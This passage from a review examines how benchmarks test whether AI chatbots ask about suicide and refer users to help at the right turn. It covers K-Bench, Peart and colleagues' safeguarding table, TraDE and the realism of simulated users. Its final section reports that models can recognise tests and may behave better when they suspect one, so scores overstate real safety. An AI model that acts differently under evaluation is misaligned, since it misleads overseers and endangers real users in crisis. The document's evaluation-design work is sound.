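K-Bench doesn't score timing separately either, and its 20-turn limit could hide delays. Some conversations ended before the model reached safety planning or a referral, and the graders marked those items as not applicable. A model that spends 15 turns building rapport may therefore lose no points for the steps it never reaches.

*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to score timing. Three experts read 12 five-turn conversations in advance and set the latest turn by which a chatbot should direct the user to real-world help. Human raters also scored whether the chatbot asked directly about safety at turns 3 and 4, when the risk was emerging. In ordinary conversations, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave appropriate help in time in 12 of 24 cases. When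 the researchers put all the user's statements so far into one prompt, the chatbots did so in 21 of 24. That prompt also told the chatbot to consider everything in it, so the gap isn't due to the format alone. ChatGPT did equally well in both formats, but these figures come from only eight conversations about suicide, so the differences between chatbots are uncertain.

Timing is hard to score because clinicians don't always agree on it. *DistressBench* (2026) describes 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The 25 models tested scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single messages, but clinicians' labels for individual turns were too inconsistent to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues' experts settled their disagreements by discussion, which produces a usable standard but may make that standard look more certain than it is. A developer could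 instead set a range of acceptable turns for each question and penalise only questions asked outside it.

### The same signs in one message or twenty-one

A user's own order of disclosure can also decide whether the model notices anything. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote a conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user also gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the 21st message or one at a time along the way. Community mental health support workers decided how strong the response should be in each case. They expected almost the same response either way, but the models did not give it:

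| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in K-Bench but only 3% here, so a good score in one test is evidently a poor guide to the other. A K-Bench user is talking about their mental health, while the user in this test wants a recipe and mentions sleeping badly in passing. The standards also differ, and Peart and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off and no system prompt.

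Two features limit the test's use for studying question order. Only the reply to the 21st message is scored, so a model gets no credit for voicing concern at turn 11, and it may have held back later because the scripted user ignored its question. The scale also rates a question about the user's wellbeing as "gentle signposting", which falls short of the standard in eight of the nine scenarios, though a direct question might be the best reply to a user who has only hinted at trouble. A version for testing sequences would score every turn and let the user answer the model's questions.

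Clinicians can play the users instead. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic, with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs. Mpathic has a commercial interest in such findings because leading AI companies pay it to improve their models, but the findings agree with those of Peart and colleagues.

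### Whether earlier disclosures change the model

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TraDE, a method for testing whether a model treats the same message differently after different histories. A language model plays a user whose disclosures follow a preset path. These disclosures range in depth from public facts, such as a job, to emotional vulnerabilities, such as feeling like a fraud. Some simulated users open up gradually, for example, while others disclose deeply from the start. The researchers then send matched messages to the model being tested and compare its replies on 26 measures, including empathy and how readily it accepts the user's view of things.

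There were 832 comparisons across four models, four depths of final message and two pairs of histories. The history changed the reply significantly in 119 of them, or 14.3%. The most common difference was in whether the model accepted the user's account. In one case, a user talked about focusing on work and climbing. After a history of gradually deepening disclosures, the model called this a smart way to manage energy, but after a history of deep disclosures throughout, it called it a "shield" against what the user really felt.

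Kwok and colleagues found that reordering a user's disclosures had little effect. They rearranged the disclosures in a rising and a falling history while keeping the average depth, the deepest disclosure and its position the same. This changed 5 of 416 comparisons for the rising history and 1 of 416 for the falling one. Varying the depth of the disclosures together with the number of turns spent on them changed 85 of 416. The models therefore seem to respond to how much the user has disclosed rather than to the sequence, though the design can't separate depth from duration or from how recent the disclosures were. The rearranged histories also stayed fairly close to the originals, so this isn't a direct comparison of rising with falling order.

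Deeper disclosures still affected the models' responses after the user changed the subject. Kwok and colleagues compared each of the four models' scores after a run of deeper disclosures with its scores in a conversation that had stayed shallow. The scores differed significantly in 38 combinations of model and measure. Four shallow turns later, 30 of these differences remained, at a median of 58% of their original size. For example, one simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to scheduling. When the user needed to find a project rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop if searching set off another attack. A real user might find this caring or might wish the model would stop mentioning the attacks.

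TraDE measures the model's behaviour. Its simulated users followed their paths whatever the model replied, so they couldn't become upset, leave or decide to lie. The users, not the model, chose what to disclose. The method is still useful for checking a trained interviewer. A developer could put "My wife would be better off without me" after ten turns about sleep hygiene in one conversation and after ten turns about grief in another, and check that the assistant asks about suicide both times.

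The first sign of risk a user mentions may also matter. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the model acknowledged risk in 85% of first turns about past self-injury but only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. It was more likely to acknowledge risk as the user disclosed more signs of it. A test that always opens with the sign the model acknowledges most often would miss its failures to acknowledge other signs when they come first.

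### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated users can sound convincing but still fail to reproduce when people disclose, which a test of question order depends on. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians typically rated the simulated users' presentation as mostly realistic and their way of communicating as somewhat realistic. The researchers had told each simulated user to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot, but clinicians' ratings of how much it disclosed matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. A developer who uses a simulated user to test how guarded people react to an early question may therefore be testing one that doesn't act guarded.

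Vowels and colleagues found that the language of their simulated users overlapped substantially with that of real users. But the real users came from 50 voice conversations that excluded anyone at risk. The comparison shows that simulated users can talk like people with everyday troubles, but not whether they admit suicidal thoughts at the same point, or after the same kind of question, as real people at risk do.

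Simulating when users leave a conversation is also difficult. In VERA-MH, the simulated users are told they may end the conversation if they feel they won't get anything more from it, and many do so in apparent frustration. This is more realistic than a user who never stops answering, but how often they leave depends on that instruction, so it can't predict how many real people would leave after an intrusive question.

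A developer could test simulated users on an experiment with a known result. The alcohol trial found higher drinking scores when questions about harm came first. If simulated users don't show the same effect, the developer has little reason to trust their reactions to a new order. But the models that simulate them may have been trained on the published trial, so a new experiment with unpublished results would be a better test. Even simulated users that pass would be more useful for finding mistakes, such as an AI interviewer that ignores a refusal, than for estimating how many people will tell the truth.

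### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model asks about suicide promptly in tests because it recognises them, the benchmark will overstate how often it does so with real users.

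Mental-health tests often contain clues that they are tests. A scripted user who never answers the model's questions is odd, and early versions of the VERA-MH users wrote several polished paragraphs and described their state of mind between asterisks. Developers can also train on published test cases, deliberately or not. K-Bench keeps its cases private for this reason, but a model can still recognise the style of a test without having seen the case.

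One way to measure whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test is to run each conversation in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the model asks the direct question much more often in the obvious version, its ordinary scores are probably too high. A small gap is less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

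It would be better to compare test results with real conversations. With users' consent, a developer could measure how often the assistant asks a follow-up question when a real user hints at danger. A model exposed to hundreds of staged crises may also treat a real user's remark about suicide as another test, which could harm that user. Developers should therefore train it to respond as if the person could be real whenever that is unclear.
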